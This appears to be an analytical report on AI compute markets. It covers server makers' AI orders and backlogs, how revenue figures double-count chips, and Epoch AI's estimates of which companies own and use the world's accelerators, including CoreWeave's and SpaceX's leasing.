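Dell took $60.2 billion of AI orders in the quarter to 30 October, almost five times as much as a year earlier (Dell, 2026). It reported more than 7,500 customers for what it calls AI Factories, its packages of AI hardware and software, and had added 4,500 of them in three quarters, according to *Dell AI Backlog Hits $132.3B* (Burke, 2026). $22 billion spread evenly over 7,500 customers is $2.9 million each, less than the price of one GB300 rack. A few customers must have bought far more than that and most of the others very little,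 so the customer count is weak evidence of broad access, though it is sometimes used that way.

Dell doesn't break down its AI revenue by type of buyer. A year earlier, it described the customers in its pipeline as a mix of neoclouds, governments and ordinary firms. Parameter's *dell stock gains as strong ai demand powers past q3 revenue miss*, a news report from that time, lists xAI and CoreWeave among the main customers for Dell's AI servers. It also mentions a deal to supply GB300 systems to the neocloud Iren for Microsoft's use. Dell would record that sale as neocloud demand, although Microsoft, a hyperscaler, gets the compute.

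Dell's managers have also used tier numbers for cloud companies. On a May 2025 call transcribed in StatementDog's *戴爾 (DELL) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, they listed "Tier 2 CSPs" (cloud service providers) among the sources of a growing pipeline.

Supermicro's figures are more helpful because they separate large buyers from small ones. In the quarter to September, sales to large data centres and other equipment makers came to $14.7 billion, or 74% of the total. Sales to ordinary firms and through dealers came to $4.9 billion, 12% less than in the June quarter. Total sales in the June quarter were $11.1 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Supermicro Q1 FY27 net sales $19.9B vs $5.0B a year ago* (2026). The share of sales from firms and dealers therefore fell from about half to about a quarter, and all of the growth between the two quarters came from Supermicro's largest accounts. Supermicro has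 warned that winning more large orders could make it more dependent on a few customers and its sales harder to predict.

Lenovo's figures are the best evidence of growth among smaller buyers. Its infrastructure sales to firms of all sizes tripled in a year, while sales to cloud companies rose by almost 170%. But these growth rates come without dollar amounts and include ordinary servers and storage. HPE has the smallest AI backlog of the three companies that published a figure for future business. Its finance arm doesn't lend to neoclouds or other high-risk customers, so HPE may have lost some large orders.

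### Why contract makers' revenue can mislead

Revenue figures from Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are useful early indicators because companies listed in Taiwan publish their revenue every month. But the totals combine servers for hyperscalers with servers for brands, and some also include laptops and phones.

The measures can differ widely. In the first quarter of 2026, Wistron's revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, according to figures Dixon collected, but IDC's ODM Direct revenue rose by just 2%. Much of the gap is probably because contract makers also build for the brands, including Dell, whose server revenue more than tripled that quarter. ODM Direct growth picked up to 35% in the second quarter, when revenue reached $89.7 billion.

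A change in who buys the chips can also inflate a contract maker's revenue. Suppose a rack sells for $4 million and contains $3 million of Nvidia parts. The contract maker books $4 million if it buys those parts and resells them in the rack, but only $1 million if the customer supplies them. A company that switched from the second arrangement to the first would report four times the revenue for the same number of racks.

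### Orders, backlog and working machines

Sales teams track possible deals in a pipeline, and Lenovo's $80 billion belongs there. Once a customer signs, the deal becomes an order and joins the backlog, where it stays until the server maker delivers:

$$\text{closing backlog} = \text{opening backlog} + \text{new orders} - \text{deliveries}$$

Cancellations and price changes can alter the total too.

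Orders and deliveries can move in opposite directions for months. In the quarter to early May 2025, Dell booked $12.1 billion of AI orders and shipped $1.8 billion of machines, leaving a backlog of $14.4 billion. The next quarter, it booked only $5.6 billion but shipped $8.2 billion. Orders alone would suggest that AI demand at Dell had halved, even though shipments had more than quadrupled. The backlog shrank by $2.7 billion to $11.7 billion that quarter, though 24/7 Wall St. (2025) described Dell as "expanding" it.

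The $132.3 billion backlog of October 2026 equals six quarters of AI server sales at the latest rate. If all of it were for Vera Rubin racks at $4.4 million to $6.5 million each, it would cover 1.5 million to 2.2 million GPUs, enough for at least fourteen clusters of 100,000. The backlog alone doesn't show whether two developers are waiting for such clusters or fourteen.

Dell has given several reasons to trust the number. *Dell and HP beat expectations, but their fortunes are diverging* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Dell checks each order for money, land, power, export compliance and the quality of the end customer. Its chief operating officer, Jeff Clarke, also said that no customer had rescheduled. Dell is "highly selective" about neoclouds and their tenants, according to MarketWatch's *Dell's stock rises as the AI boom helps sales more than double* (2026). These checks should make cancellations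 less likely, but they also favour neoclouds that already have a strong tenant, so the backlog may include fewer newcomers.

IDC found that buyers were ordering further ahead to protect themselves against shortages and price rises, which it sees as stockpiling rather than a change in underlying demand. Some orders booked in 2026 may therefore be ones that buyers would otherwise have placed in 2027. Deliveries could also be postponed if neoclouds face delays in securing finance, buildings or power.

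Server makers also hold hardware for a time before delivering it. Dell's inventories grew from $10.4 billion to $29.4 billion in a year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Dell Technologies Q3 2027* (2026). Part of that is memory and PC parts, but it probably also includes accelerators that Nvidia has already reported as sold. Dell says it can have a rack running within six hours of delivery, but a cluster of hundreds of racks takes much longer.

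### Higher prices and more machines

A server maker's revenue is the number of units it sells multiplied by their average price. For GPU servers in the second quarter of 2026, IDC has units down by 10.8% from a year earlier and the average price up by 43.6%, from about $118,600 to $170,200:

$$0.892 \times 1.436 \approx 1.281$$

Revenue rose by 28% while the number of servers fell from roughly 575,000 to 514,000, so the average price per server went up. IDC attributes the higher prices mainly to memory and the rationing of components. More powerful machines also raise the average price, but in that case buyers get more compute for the extra money.

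The fall in units doesn't prove that fewer accelerators reached customers, because a unit might be an older server with eight GPUs, a cheap one with a single graphics card, or part of a rack. An NVL72 rack costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $178,000 to $194,000 for each of its eighteen compute trays. That is close to IDC's average, so IDC may count each tray as a server, though it doesn't specify this in its notes. If it does, a buyer that replaces one eight-GPU server with two four-GPU trays doubles the unit count but has the same number of GPUs. If IDC counts the whole rack as one server, replacing nine eight-GPU servers with one rack reduces the unit count from nine to one, again with the same number of GPUs.

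Ordinary servers have the same problem in a simpler form. Dell's revenue from traditional servers and networking rose by 235% in the quarter to October. IDC estimated that the average price of a server without accelerators was 33.5% higher in the second quarter. If Dell's prices rose by that much, it sold about 2.5 times as many servers. If its prices tripled, in line with the steepest increases reported in the market, it sold only about 12% more.

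Server revenue will probably keep growing faster than shipments through the year. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) forecasts that revenue will grow by about 54% in 2026 and shipments by only about 12%, which implies that the average server will cost nearly 40% more than in 2025.

### One order in three companies' accounts

Suppose a neocloud orders 100 racks containing a total of 7,200 Nvidia GPUs from a server maker that uses Dell's financial calendar. Each rack costs $4 million, of which $3 million goes to Nvidia. The dates and amounts are invented. Rental income is again based on an assumed $3 per GPU-hour and 80% use.

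| Date in 2026 | Event | Nvidia | Server maker | Neocloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Neocloud signs the order and pays a 10% deposit | – | $400 million added to orders and backlog | $40 million paid in advance |
| 20 April | Nvidia delivers its parts to the server maker | $300 million of revenue | $300 million added to inventory | – |
| 15 July | Server maker delivers the racks | – | $400 million of revenue, and the same amount leaves the backlog | $400 million of equipment |
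| 1 October | The cluster starts work | – | – | $38 million of rental revenue by the end of the year |

Nvidia's quarter ended on 26 April, so the sale appears in its spring results, more than five months before anyone can use the chips. The server maker's revenue appears in the quarter to 31 July. The racks wait another eleven weeks for power, cabling and tests, so that revenue doesn't mean they are running. The time from order to first use is nearly eight months.

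Adding Nvidia's revenue, the server maker's revenue and the value of the neocloud's equipment gives $1.1 billion for $400 million of hardware. If Microsoft rents the cluster, its payments will add another figure for the same 7,200 GPUs. An analyst can avoid counting the same hardware more than once by using a single point in the chain, such as the equipment the neocloud owns, or by adding only what each seller contributed. Here, Nvidia contributed $300 million and the server maker contributed $100 million of other parts, labour and profit.

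A price rise would distort the figures further. If the server maker raised its price by 25% in June and the neocloud agreed, the order would add $500 million to both the server maker's revenue and the recorded value of the neocloud's equipment, but it would still be for 7,200 GPUs.

The industry totals overlap in the same way. Nvidia reported $89.0 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter to July 2026, and IDC counted $87.4 billion of GPU server sales between April and June. Adding the two to get $176.4 billion would count most of the chips twice. IDC's figure is slightly lower than Nvidia's, even though a finished server contains memory, processors and other parts that Nvidia doesn't sell. This is probably partly because many servers delivered that spring contained chips Nvidia had sold in earlier quarters, when its sales were lower. Nvidia's figure also includes network equipment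 that sits outside the servers.

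## Estimating who owns the accelerators

Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's accelerators by dividing the chipmakers' sales among the final owners, without using the server makers' accounts. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Tests support that share well, but the estimate for everyone outside the named companies, including most customers of the smaller server brands, is much less reliable.

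Epoch AI defines ownership informally. According to its *FAQ*, the aim is to describe who controls the compute, so it credits a company with a whole data centre even if outside investors own part of it. The totals count chips delivered since 2022, including those that are not yet running or have been retired.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia rarely says how many GPUs it has sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales therefore works backwards from Nvidia's quarterly revenue from computing products, after removing 1% to 5% for software and cloud services. Nvidia's remarks to investors give a rough idea of how the rest divides among chip models. The number of chips of each model is then

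$$N = \frac{R \times s}{p}$$

where $R$ is hardware revenue, $s$ is the model's share of it and $p$ is the average price.

In the quarter to January 2026, for example, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $62.3 billion. Networking made up about 16% of that, leaving about $52 billion. If customers spent all of it on GB300-generation GPUs at $43,000 each, near the middle of the range Epoch AI uses, they bought about 1.2 million GPUs. A Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100e, so these purchases added roughly 3 million H100e, at about $17,000 per H100e.

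Price is the least certain input to Epoch AI's model, but Huang's shipment figures offer a check on the model's totals. Huang said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells, excluding sales to China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, a total about 7% below Huang's in H100 equivalents. Estimates for a single chip type in a single quarter are less certain. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate.

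The estimate for Google's TPUs starts with Broadcom's revenue from AI chips, which was about $20 billion in 2025. Custom accelerators made up about 65% of that revenue, and Google probably accounted for about 90% of custom accelerator sales. That puts Google's spending at around $12 billion. Epoch AI calculates the price of a TPU by adding up the cost of its parts and applying Broadcom's estimated profit margin. A TPUv7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a 60% margin.

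The main figure for Trainium comes from Amazon, which announced in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI had previously estimated 2.5 million from the size of Amazon's data centres. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that correction and a 36% increase in estimated TPU compute, made after experts advised that Google had moved to newer TPU models faster than assumed. The custom-chip figures could therefore change substantially again.

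### Dividing Nvidia's chips among owners

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners begins with the largest cloud companies' combined share. Nvidia has given approximate figures when announcing its results:

| Quarter ending | Group Nvidia described | Share of data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud service providers | about 45% |
| January 2025 | Large cloud service providers | about 50% |
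| April 2025 | Large cloud service providers | just under 50% |
| July 2025 | Large cloud service providers | about 50% |
| January 2026 | Top five cloud providers and hyperscalers | slightly over 50% |

Epoch AI assumes that the cloud providers are Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and that the January 2026 group adds Meta. It also assumes that Nvidia counts chips these companies bought through server makers. This last assumption is reasonable because so much of Nvidia's hardware goes through intermediaries that direct purchases alone could hardly reach half.

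Analysts' estimates help divide the total among companies. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, more than twice the 224,000 bought by Meta, the second-largest buyer. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. Data-centre products made up about 88% of that revenue, so Microsoft's share of data-centre sales was about 21%.

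Comparable estimates for 2025 were scarce, so Epoch AI used the companies' capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia hardware would have made up a smaller proportion of Meta's investment in a year when Meta was expanding its AI data centres, so Epoch AI raised its estimate to 13%. Oracle invested about half as much as Meta, which would suggest a share of about 6%, but Epoch AI estimated 7% to 8% because Oracle leases its buildings and spends most of its investment budget on equipment.

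| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% |
| Total | about 53% | 59–60% |

For the quarter to January 2026, Epoch AI reduced all five shares until they added up to 53%, to match Nvidia's "slightly over 50%".

Epoch AI uses different evidence for other owners. It estimates xAI's holdings from the capacity of the company's Memphis data centres, and official Chinese purchases mainly from sales of the weaker chips Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. It assigns TPUs to Google, Trainium chips to Amazon and Huawei's accelerators to Chinese companies as a group. For AMD, it relies on Omdia's finding that Meta bought about half of AMD's main 2024 accelerator and Microsoft about 30%.

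### Correcting for the hyperscalers' discount

A company that pays less per chip gets more chips for the same share of revenue. Let $P$ be the full price, $d$ the hyperscalers' discount and $h$ their share of the market. Hyperscalers pay $P(1-d)$ and everyone else pays $P$, so the average price is

$$hP(1-d) + (1-h)P = P(1-hd)$$

Dividing revenue by this average price gives too few chips for the hyperscalers. The correction is the average price divided by the price they actually pay:

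$$\frac{P(1-hd)}{P(1-d)} = \frac{1-hd}{1-d}$$

With $h$ at 50% and SemiAnalysis' discount of 5% to 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06, and Epoch AI multiplies the hyperscalers' chip counts by it.

In this formula, $h$ is a share of chips, while Nvidia's statements are about revenue. Starting from a revenue share $s$, the exact factor is $1/(1-d(1-s))$, which is 1.03 to 1.05 when $s$ is 50%. Discounted buyers who account for half of Nvidia's revenue therefore receive 51% to 53% of its chips. Even if the true discount were 15%, they would receive only 54%, so the estimate depends much more on the revenue share than on the discount.

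### Who owned what at the end of 2025

Many of these inputs are ranges, so Epoch AI runs Monte Carlo simulations. In each run, a program picks a value from every range and calculates what each company owns. After thousands of runs, the median result is the headline estimate, and the interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Two companies' intervals can overlap even when their ranking is fairly certain. For instance, if Nvidia sold more GPUs than expected, Microsoft and Amazon would both own more, and Microsoft could still be ahead in nearly every run.

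Google came first, with about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The world total was therefore about 20 million, which allows a rough breakdown:

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 9.2 million | 46% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
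| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese owners, official purchases | 1 million | 5% |
| Everyone else | 3.4 million | 17% |

TPUs supplied almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. They also account for much of the five companies' lead. The five own about 60% of all Nvidia compute, which is roughly 40% of the world's total compute. TPUs add another 20 percentage points and Trainium2 chips nearly five. Most of the rest of the five companies' share is probably AMD GPUs and older Amazon chips. Epoch AI leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's custom chips, so the true share may be slightly higher.

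Chinese companies' share fell over the period, and in the year to April 2026 Huawei overtook Nvidia as their main source of computing power, at least by rated speed. A separate Epoch AI series, which uses customs records to estimate where chips end up, puts about 10% of the compute added since 2022 in China and 72% in the United States. Location and ownership differ because companies build data centres abroad. The 5% figure also excludes smuggled chips.

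#### Why older figures are lower

In an April 2026 newsletter post, Epoch AI estimated that the five companies owned about two-thirds of world compute, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. These shares are lower than 71% and 63% mainly because Epoch AI had counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, crediting them to Oracle without fully subtracting them from the "Other" category. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) dates the correction to 15 April and puts the excess at about 1 million H100e.

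The five companies' 14.2 million H100e make up 68% of a 21 million total and 71% of a 20 million total. Comparing the old two-thirds with the new 71% would therefore suggest a rise in concentration that never happened. The 60% in Epoch AI's current documentation is the five companies' share of Nvidia compute alone.

### CoreWeave's fleet

CoreWeave is the only neocloud with its own published estimate, because it discloses enough about its electricity use to check the GPU count. During 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs, almost all of them H100s or H200s, and 290 megawatts of capacity. That is 1,472 watts per GPU, including power for the rest of the server and the network.

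In 2025 CoreWeave reported its power capacity every quarter but not its GPU count. Capacity rose from 360 to 850 megawatts. To estimate the count, Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China and installed them after a delay that shrank from about three months to five weeks during the year. At 2,080 watts for a B200 and 2,258 for a B300, the new capacity could hold about 247,000 GPUs. CoreWeave would then have had 497,000 GPUs installed at the end of the year, equivalent to 781,000 H100s. Including chips waiting for power, the total would be 520,000 GPUs, equivalent to 852,000 H100s.

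Epoch AI's figure of 79,000 GPUs for the waiting stock doesn't fit its total of 520,000, because including it would bring the total to 576,000. The 79,000 looks like everything CoreWeave expected to install in the first quarter of 2026, when it planned to add 145 to 200 megawatts. The middle of that range is enough for about 78,000 Blackwell GPUs. Under the method, CoreWeave would have held only about 40% of those chips at year-end, or roughly 31,000. That brings the total to 528,000, which is within Epoch AI's interval of 507,000 to 534,000, so the published total is probably sound.

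Two independent checks support the estimate of CoreWeave's installed chips. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the company's revenue of $5.1 billion. OpenAI's Abilene data centre, which uses similar hardware, has about 864 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would hold 734,000 H100e, 6% less than the estimate.

### Testing the 71%

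Replacing Epoch AI's 53% for the January 2026 quarter with the 68% that Nvidia's revised table gives for Hyperscale raises the five companies' share of the world total from 71% to just under 73%. The effect is small because only about 73% of that quarter fell before the end of 2025, and the chips sold in those weeks came to about 2.2 million H100e. Assigning another 15% of them to the five companies adds 320,000 H100e.

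Even that is probably too much, because the 68% includes the company that Nvidia moved into Hyperscale in August. Without that company, Nvidia's earlier table gives 54%, almost the same as Epoch AI's figure. If the company is SpaceX, as seems likely, Epoch AI already counts its chips separately under xAI, so the revision hardly affects the 71%.

Nvidia's hardware sales to the moved company also fit Epoch AI's estimate for xAI fairly well. At roughly $28,000 per H100e in fiscal 2025 and $17,000 in fiscal 2026, again excluding networking, the company had bought about 650,000 H100e by late October 2025 and 950,000 by the end of December. Epoch AI's figure of 550,000 mostly reflects chips already in operation, so a delay of a few months between purchase and operation would explain most of the difference. In that case, SpaceX owned considerably more at the end of the year than Epoch AI estimated.

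Nvidia's older statements are harder to reconcile. For the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia told investors that large cloud providers made up just under 50% of data-centre revenue. In its May 2026 table, the whole Hyperscale category, which also includes consumer internet companies such as Meta, accounts for only 45% of the same quarter. Nvidia may once have counted CoreWeave or another AI cloud as a large cloud provider. If so, Epoch AI gave the five companies too large a share for part of 2025.

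The next table shows how much these doubts matter. Each row changes one assumption, and the results are approximate.

| Assumption | Five companies' share of world compute |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 71% |
| Nvidia's revised share, January 2026 quarter only | 73% |
| Nvidia's revised shares, all of fiscal 2026 | 73% |
| Nvidia's May shares, all of fiscal 2026 | 70% |
| TPUs at the bottom of their interval | 70% |
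| TPUs at the top of their interval | 72% |
| SpaceX counted as a sixth company | 74–76% |

None of these changes takes the share below two-thirds. A bigger problem is that, at the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's headline estimate still stopped at December 2025, although the organisation had updated its chip sales data on 24 November. Epoch AI found that the compute sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. At that rate, the total stock would have doubled by the end of September 2026.

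If it did, and the five companies bought 59% of the new compute, their share would now be 65%. That is possible, since Nvidia's Hyperscale share was 55% to 57% in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027, and that probably includes SpaceX. The five also no longer receive every TPU. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to take about one gigawatt of TPUs in 2026, or some 600,000 chips. That would be about 1.4 million H100e, more than CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025. However, the five companies' share would have fallen below half only if they had bought less than 29% of the new compute, which is very unlikely given those Nvidia sales and their custom chips.

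### What is known about everyone else

No comprehensive breakdown exists of who owns the remaining 3.4 million H100e. They could belong to 34 organisations with 100,000 H100e each, or to almost 1,900 organisations with ten Grace Blackwell racks each.

Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of the unallocated Nvidia compute. If so, much of it must belong to companies that are small or based outside the United States and Europe. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in those two regions combined. If that also holds for compute, those 15 together own less than 0.85 million H100e, or a quarter of the unallocated compute, an average of under 57,000 each. A few of them could still be large enough to train a competitive model.

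Sovereign AI projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. At Blackwell prices, that revenue would buy up to 1.4 million H100e. Adding this figure to the neoclouds' total would count some chips twice, because neoclouds own many of the projects. Tesla, one of the few individual owners with a published figure, reported 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025. The remainder also includes chips owned by national laboratories, AI companies and ordinary firms that run their own machines, and some chips that smugglers took to China.

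The remainder is the world total minus the named owners' holdings, so any error in those estimates carries over into it. The Oracle error inflated the world total by 5% but made the remainder almost 30% too large. If the five companies own 5% more than Epoch AI estimates, and the world total is right, the remainder shrinks by a fifth. A year-to-year change of that size could therefore come from a revised estimate rather than from purchases.

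Owners can also add compute rapidly while their share of the total falls. World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*. At that rate, it grew about eightfold between early 2024 and the end of 2025. The share held by everyone outside the five companies fell from 37% to 29% over that period, so their combined compute grew about sixfold. Many organisations may have acquired far more computing power while falling further behind the largest owners.

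Most buyers from Tier 2 OEMs probably belong in the remainder, but the remainder doesn't measure those brands' sales. It also includes customers of Dell and Supermicro and neoclouds that bought directly from contract makers, and it excludes any machines that small brands sold to CoreWeave or a hyperscaler. Brands outside the four leaders had 18% of server revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to IDC. That is close to the remainder's 17% only by coincidence, because IDC's figure covers one quarter's sales and the remainder is a stock of chips built up over several years.

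Analysts could use Epoch AI's method for CoreWeave to separate other neoclouds from the remainder, as long as those companies publish their power capacity and describe their hardware. At 864 H100e per megawatt, a neocloud that owns and runs 116 megawatts of Blackwell systems has about 100,000 H100e, whichever server maker supplied them.

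## Finding out who uses the accelerators

A neocloud's power capacity gives a good idea of how many accelerators it owns, but a single tenant may be using most of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had available, whether or not they owned it. In December 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI together had the use of about 6.1 million H100e, probably a little under two-fifths of all the AI compute then running.

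Epoch AI counts capacity as used if a developer can use it for research, training or inference, even if some of it sits idle at times. By this definition, OpenAI and Anthropic use far more capacity than they own, while the labs at Google and Meta receive only part of their parent companies' chips. SpaceX bought its chips for its own lab and then leased some of them to competitors.

### Working from electricity and spending

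OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year were the same mix of models that Nvidia sold about one quarter earlier. For example, if Nvidia sold equal numbers of H100s that need 1,500 watts each and older A100s that need 1,000, the method would assign 60% of OpenAI's new power to H100s and 40% to A100s. The method gives 1.74 million H100e for the end of 2025, or about 920 per megawatt.

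The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's gigawatts refer to computing equipment alone, as Epoch AI thinks they probably do. If they also include cooling and other building loads, OpenAI had only a little over a million H100e. OpenAI's reported spending supports the higher estimate. It paid $16.3 billion for cloud compute in 2025, which corresponds to 1.64 million H100e by December at that year's rental prices.

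The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. It comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI had an interest in looking bigger than its competitor. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips took up 52% of Anthropic's power and provided 754 H100e per megawatt, while its GPUs and TPUs provided 977. With a central estimate of 1,377 megawatts, the result is

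$$1{,}377 \times (0.52 \times 754 + 0.48 \times 977) \approx 1.19 \text{ million H100e}$$

Anthropic's spending suggests it had less compute than this estimate. It reportedly paid $6.8 billion for compute in 2025, or 42% of OpenAI's bill, but the estimate puts its compute at 68% of OpenAI's. The gap could arise because Trainium and TPU capacity is cheaper than GPU capacity, and because Anthropic may have added much of it late in the year. Known sites also make a total of a million H100e plausible. The Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. A site in Mississippi with another 200,000 probably served Anthropic too, and Anthropic rented GPUs and TPUs elsewhere.

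For Google DeepMind, the problem is how Google divides its own chips. Let $F$ be Google's running compute, $c$ the share that goes to Google Cloud, and $a$ and $b$ DeepMind's shares of the cloud and internal portions. DeepMind then has

$$F\,[\,c\,a + (1-c)\,b\,]$$

Epoch AI estimates $F$ at 3.42 million H100e, after allowing for chips that Google had bought but not yet installed. Google's finance chief has said that $c$ is about one half. The other two inputs, 35% for $a$ and 57% for $b$, are largely guesses. The figure for $a$ reflects businesses' use of DeepMind's Gemini models through Google Cloud. The estimate for Meta's laboratory depends on a similar guess that the laboratory receives about half of Meta's running compute.

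| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and an estimated split |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A competitor's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and an estimated split |
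| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Capacity of its Memphis data centres |

The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. SpaceXAI's figure is the most certain, although Epoch AI now gives a slightly higher median of 635,000 in its documentation.

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 31% of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold by then. Many of those chips were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The five developers' share would be 38% in the first case and 51% in the second. But slower installation would also leave Google and Meta with fewer running chips. With the lowest operating shares Epoch AI considers likely for those two companies, the five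 developers would have had about 5.6 million H100e, or 47% of the 12 million. So they probably used less than half of the world's running compute.

But their share was rising. The same method puts the five at about 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, so their compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. The 2024 figures for Google and Meta are particularly rough.

The other 10 million or so H100e in operation were not all available to newcomers. Google and Meta were using or renting out up to 2.7 million of these outside their laboratories, and some of Google's share went to Anthropic. Epoch AI suggests much of the rest went to smaller language-model developers, companies running open models, and systems for images, audio, biology, robotics and recommendations. The five-developer total also leaves out the leading Chinese laboratories and the machines on which Microsoft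 runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Those machines could add up to a quarter to OpenAI's figure.

### Following chips through a neocloud

CoreWeave's filings are the easiest place to see who rents from a neocloud. Like Nvidia, CoreWeave reports the share of revenue from each customer above 10%, but identifies those customers only by letter. The figures in the table come from *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026), except those for the quarter to March 2026, which come from Epoch AI.

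| Quarter ending | CoreWeave's revenue | Shares of customers above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $1.4 billion | 67% |
| March 2026 | about $2 billion | 45% and 20% |
| June 2026 | $2.6 billion | 36%, 26% and 10% |
| September 2026 | $3.7 billion | 30% and 24% |

Epoch AI is almost certain that the two large customers in March were Microsoft and OpenAI. The later shares are harder to assign, because CoreWeave warns that the same letter may stand for different companies in different periods. Microsoft and OpenAI could still be the top two, or Meta could have replaced one of them. CoreWeave (2025) put its total commitments from OpenAI at up to $22.4 billion and a new contract with Meta at up to $14.2 billion.

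CoreWeave's two largest customers paid it about $1.3 billion in the March 2026 quarter and $2 billion in the September quarter, but their combined share of its revenue fell from 65% to 54%, which looks like broader access. The other 46% of September's revenue came from at least five customers, since none reached 10%, and Meta was probably one of them if it wasn't in the top two. But CoreWeave said that about 90% of its growth over the year came from existing customers, so new ones brought in only about $230 million, or 6% of the September quarter's revenue.

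A large contract can take a long time to turn into compute. Meta's contract with CoreWeave, spread evenly to the end of 2031, is worth about $2.3 billion a year. But in the March quarter no customer beyond the top two reached 10% of CoreWeave's revenue, so Meta was paying at a rate of less than $800 million a year, and at least two-thirds of the capacity was still to come. By the autumn CoreWeave's backlog of such commitments was about $132.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

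Microsoft adds another link to the chain because it rents capacity from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. If Microsoft was the 45% customer, it paid CoreWeave about $900 million in the March quarter. At August 2025 contract prices, that would cover 260,000 to 320,000 H100e, though older and more expensive contracts would reduce the number. For the GB300 systems that Iren is buying for Microsoft's use, Nvidia sells to Dell, Dell sells to Iren, Iren rents to Microsoft, and Microsoft may rent to an AI developer such as OpenAI.

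Meta also rents accelerators. Besides the CoreWeave contract, it agreed to pay Nebius $3 billion over five years and Google $10 billion over six, and it reportedly signed a $20 billion deal with Oracle. Nebius made 33% of its revenue in the September 2026 quarter from one customer it didn't name.

SpaceX's leases are the clearest case of chips changing users without changing owners. In May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Dell and Supermicro had equipped for xAI, and part of the newer Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone has about 280,000 H100e. Google is paying $920 million a month for another 110,000 GPUs from October 2026, and the start-up Reflection AI leases capacity for $150 million a month. The three leases total almost $28 billion a year, of which Anthropic and Google pay 94%.

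After the Anthropic deal, SpaceXAI had roughly 1.1 million of SpaceX's 1.4 million H100e left for its own work. Google's GPUs, if they are Blackwells as Epoch AI presumes, take up another 280,000. Crediting every chip in Memphis to SpaceXAI would therefore overstate its compute and miss a large part of what Anthropic and Google have.

Nvidia's latest annual report also shows that the final user of accelerators can be a different company from the buyer. According to the report, "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers, though Nvidia gave no percentage. OpenAI describes itself with the same phrase.

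### National programmes, firms and start-ups

Sovereign projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, but private neoclouds run many of them, so the revenue doesn't show how much compute public researchers got. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes scientific supercomputers from private training clusters and commercial cloud regions. A public supercomputer may have thousands of GPUs and still be unavailable for a long training run, because it has to serve many scientific projects. The presence of a cloud region is even weaker evidence of compute for such a run, because the region may contain few accelerators.

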